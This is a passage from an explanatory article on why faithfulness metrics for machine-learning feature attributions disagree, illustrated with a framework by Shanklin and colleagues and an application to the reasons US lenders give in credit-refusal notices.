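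*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty instead of its predictions. Two metrics that were supposed to measure the same property had a correlation close to zero, so they can hardly both be good measures of it. The study also ran each attribution method repeatedly on the same inputs. On a wine dataset, SHAP's feature rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of at most 0.014, compared with at least 0.96 for Integrated Gradients. Yet SHAP had the best RIS score. It had spread importance almost evenly across the 11 features, so its values changed little between runs even though their order changed a lot.

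### Testing metrics on transparent models

A third test uses models simple enough for people to read, such as a short formula, so the tester can work out the right explanation. A good metric should rank that explanation first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness metrics on transparent models and concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" (quoted in Shanklin and colleagues).

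This is the closest of the three to a test of validity, but it needs a model for which the right attribution is undisputed. A weighted sum such as 0.5·job + 0.3·guarantor + 0.2·savings qualifies if the baseline is zero and the applicant has all three. In that case, the right attribution gets the best score on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. The lending rule has no undisputed attribution, so if the tester chose one, a metric could fail the test just because it reflected a different choice.

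Passing the test on simple models is only weak evidence about complex ones. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried a similar approach, using images for which they could derive the correct maps. This approach limited them to very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from their more realistic network.

### Three readings of the disagreement

What a bank should do about conflicting metrics depends on why they conflict. There are three main views:

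- The metrics are noisy measurements of one thing. Better software, more samples and averaging should then bring them closer together.
- The metrics ask different questions. More samples would make each answer more precise, but the answers would still differ, and the bank would have to decide which question it cares about.
- Faithfulness is too vague to be a goal. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility for networks that work on graphs, where they wrote that it may not be "a sensible design goal". They also recommended choosing a metric's settings to suit the task, which is close to the second view.

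Shanklin and colleagues defend the second view. They argue that "faithful" has a clear core meaning, which is that the explanation makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But an attribution doesn't specify whether its top features were necessary, sufficient or merely more important than the rest, and nobody can check its accuracy without knowing which of these it claims.

### The parts of a faithfulness metric

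Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight metrics in one common form:

faithfulness = A over x′ of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

The comparisons are between the original input x and altered inputs x′. The assessment rule ℓ states which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation A, usually an average, combines the assessments into one number. The explanation has to affect either the choice of altered inputs or the assessment. The eight metrics fill in the form as follows:

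| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbations from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the drop accurately | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Sets with more attribution cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score drops | One comparison |
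| AOPC | More and more top features removed | The score drops | Average |
| PGI | Noise on top features | The score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | More and more top features restored | The score is high | Average |
| PGU | Noise on all other features | The score hardly changes | Average |

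Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment rule and differ only in how many features they remove. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims, so they will still disagree on some models, however much data is added.

Each rebuilt version must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original metric does. Shanklin and colleagues take this as evidence against the first view, because it means the differences in the table come from how the metrics are defined, not from errors in calculating them.

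Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker case against the third view. They find that all eight metrics share one standard of accuracy, the model's output on the original and altered inputs, but they allow only metrics with this standard into the framework. This excludes ROAR, because it retrains the model, and tests that randomise the model's weights. They also mention the possible view that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the network's internal computation, but agreement among eight metrics based only on outputs cannot rule that out.

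### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and partly to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. In 2025, the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how the rule applies to complex algorithms, but the requirement still stands.

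Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse.
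4. Name the factors with the largest shares, for example the top two.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that step 4 always picks the notice with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation. In this version, the tester replaces random groups of factors with the reference applicant's values. For each group, the tester records how far the score drops and what share of the notice's factors the group contains, then correlates the two. The chance of choosing a particular group D is proportional to

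1 / (C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|))

where m is the number of factors, |D| is the number in the group, and C(m, |D|) is the number of possible groups of that size. A bank that adopts the procedure has therefore chosen a faithfulness metric, whether or not it realises this.

They then ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies two of this metric's choices, starting with the reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and one example in the official guidance compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Both facts favour a reference close to the cut-off. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, with values at a favourable 75th percentile for every feature.

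The other choice, how to divide an effect between factors that act together, is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so the two interacting factors get 2 each, and the notice names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

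Scoring three possible notices with removal tests shows the conflict:

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Drop if both are corrected | Rise above the reference from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, missed payments | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third column corresponds to comprehensiveness and favours the second notice. The last column corresponds to sufficiency and, like the Shapley values, favours the first. Comprehensiveness seems the better guide here for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

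If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would omit both, as with the job and the guarantor in the lending rule. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports a reference near the cut-off but does not settle how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work, so their framework narrows the lender's choice of metric but does not determine it.

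### How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

The framework explains why metrics would disagree even with perfect measurements, and measurement error adds to the disagreement. Suppose two explanations have true faithfulness correlations of 0.50 and 0.55, and a tester estimates each from a separate sample of 100 random feature sets. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the worse explanation will score higher about 31% of the time. Two testers using the same metric could therefore rank the explanations differently.

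Noise also makes different metrics look less related than they are. A standard formula from psychological testing corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r1 × r2)

Here r1 and r2 are each metric's correlation with a repeat of itself. The highest correlation in the first row of Tomsett and colleagues' results is 0.34. If r1 and r2 were both 0.6, the corrected correlation would be about 0.57.

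Tomsett and colleagues did not measure these repeat correlations, which they considered irrelevant because the model and the attribution methods always gave the same output for the same input. But one of their two ways of removing a pixel replaced it with a random colour, so repeating the test would have changed the scores. Without repeats, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement in their results was noise.

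Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as measurement error. AOPC scores computed by replacing pixels with an average colour had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 with scores computed using random colours. If both replacements are meant to simulate a missing pixel, the difference is measurement error. If the tester wants to know what happens when a pixel takes the average colour, the two versions measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be classified either way. Software bugs and metrics that nearly always return 0 are measurement faults whatever the tester wants to know.

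A tester can separate random disagreement between metrics from other kinds by repeating each metric with new random samples and then increasing the number of samples. Any disagreement that shrinks as samples are added was noise. The rest could come from metrics measuring different things, unrealistic inputs or bugs, and the tester can tell which only by examining the metrics.

### Averaging ranks across metrics

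Many studies deal with conflicting metrics by averaging. Klein and colleagues criticise averaging raw scores, because metrics have different scales and a few extreme values can dominate. Instead, they take the median score for each dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods separately for each metric. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Saifullah and colleagues also average ranks within each quality.

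Ranks put metrics with different scales on a common one but lose the size of the differences, so first and second place may be almost tied or far apart. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison, so adding a method can put one existing method ahead of another even though neither has changed. Suppose method P beats Q on one metric and Q beats P on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If a third method comes last on the first metric and between Q and P on the second, P's average worsens to 2 while Q's stays at 1.5.

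Averaging ranks across metrics also gives extra weight to similar metrics. RIS, ROS and RRS make up half of the six stability metrics, but they share the same numerator, and for images in LATEC they gave almost identical ranks to most methods. As a result, the plain gradient has a better average rank than Integrated Gradients (5.5 against 8.3, where lower is better). If the three were counted as one metric, the averages would be 6.75 and 6.67, and Integrated Gradients would be slightly ahead.

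Averaging metrics makes sense if they are noisy measurements of the same property and their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. If they measure different properties, the average may not measure any of them. For example, Integrated Gradients' average stability rank of 8.3 poorly describes a method that came first on two metrics and 11th or lower on the other four. LATEC's standard deviations reveal such splits, which is clearly better than reporting the average alone, but they cannot show which metrics matter for a particular use.

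Averaging repeated runs of one metric is much safer, because every run measures the same thing. A bank preparing refusal notices could choose a metric that measures what happens when an applicant corrects the listed factors, use a reference near the cut-off, and average over enough samples for a stable result. It could report the other metrics separately, so that a method that scores well on the chosen metric but terribly on others gets a closer look before any applicant receives its explanations.
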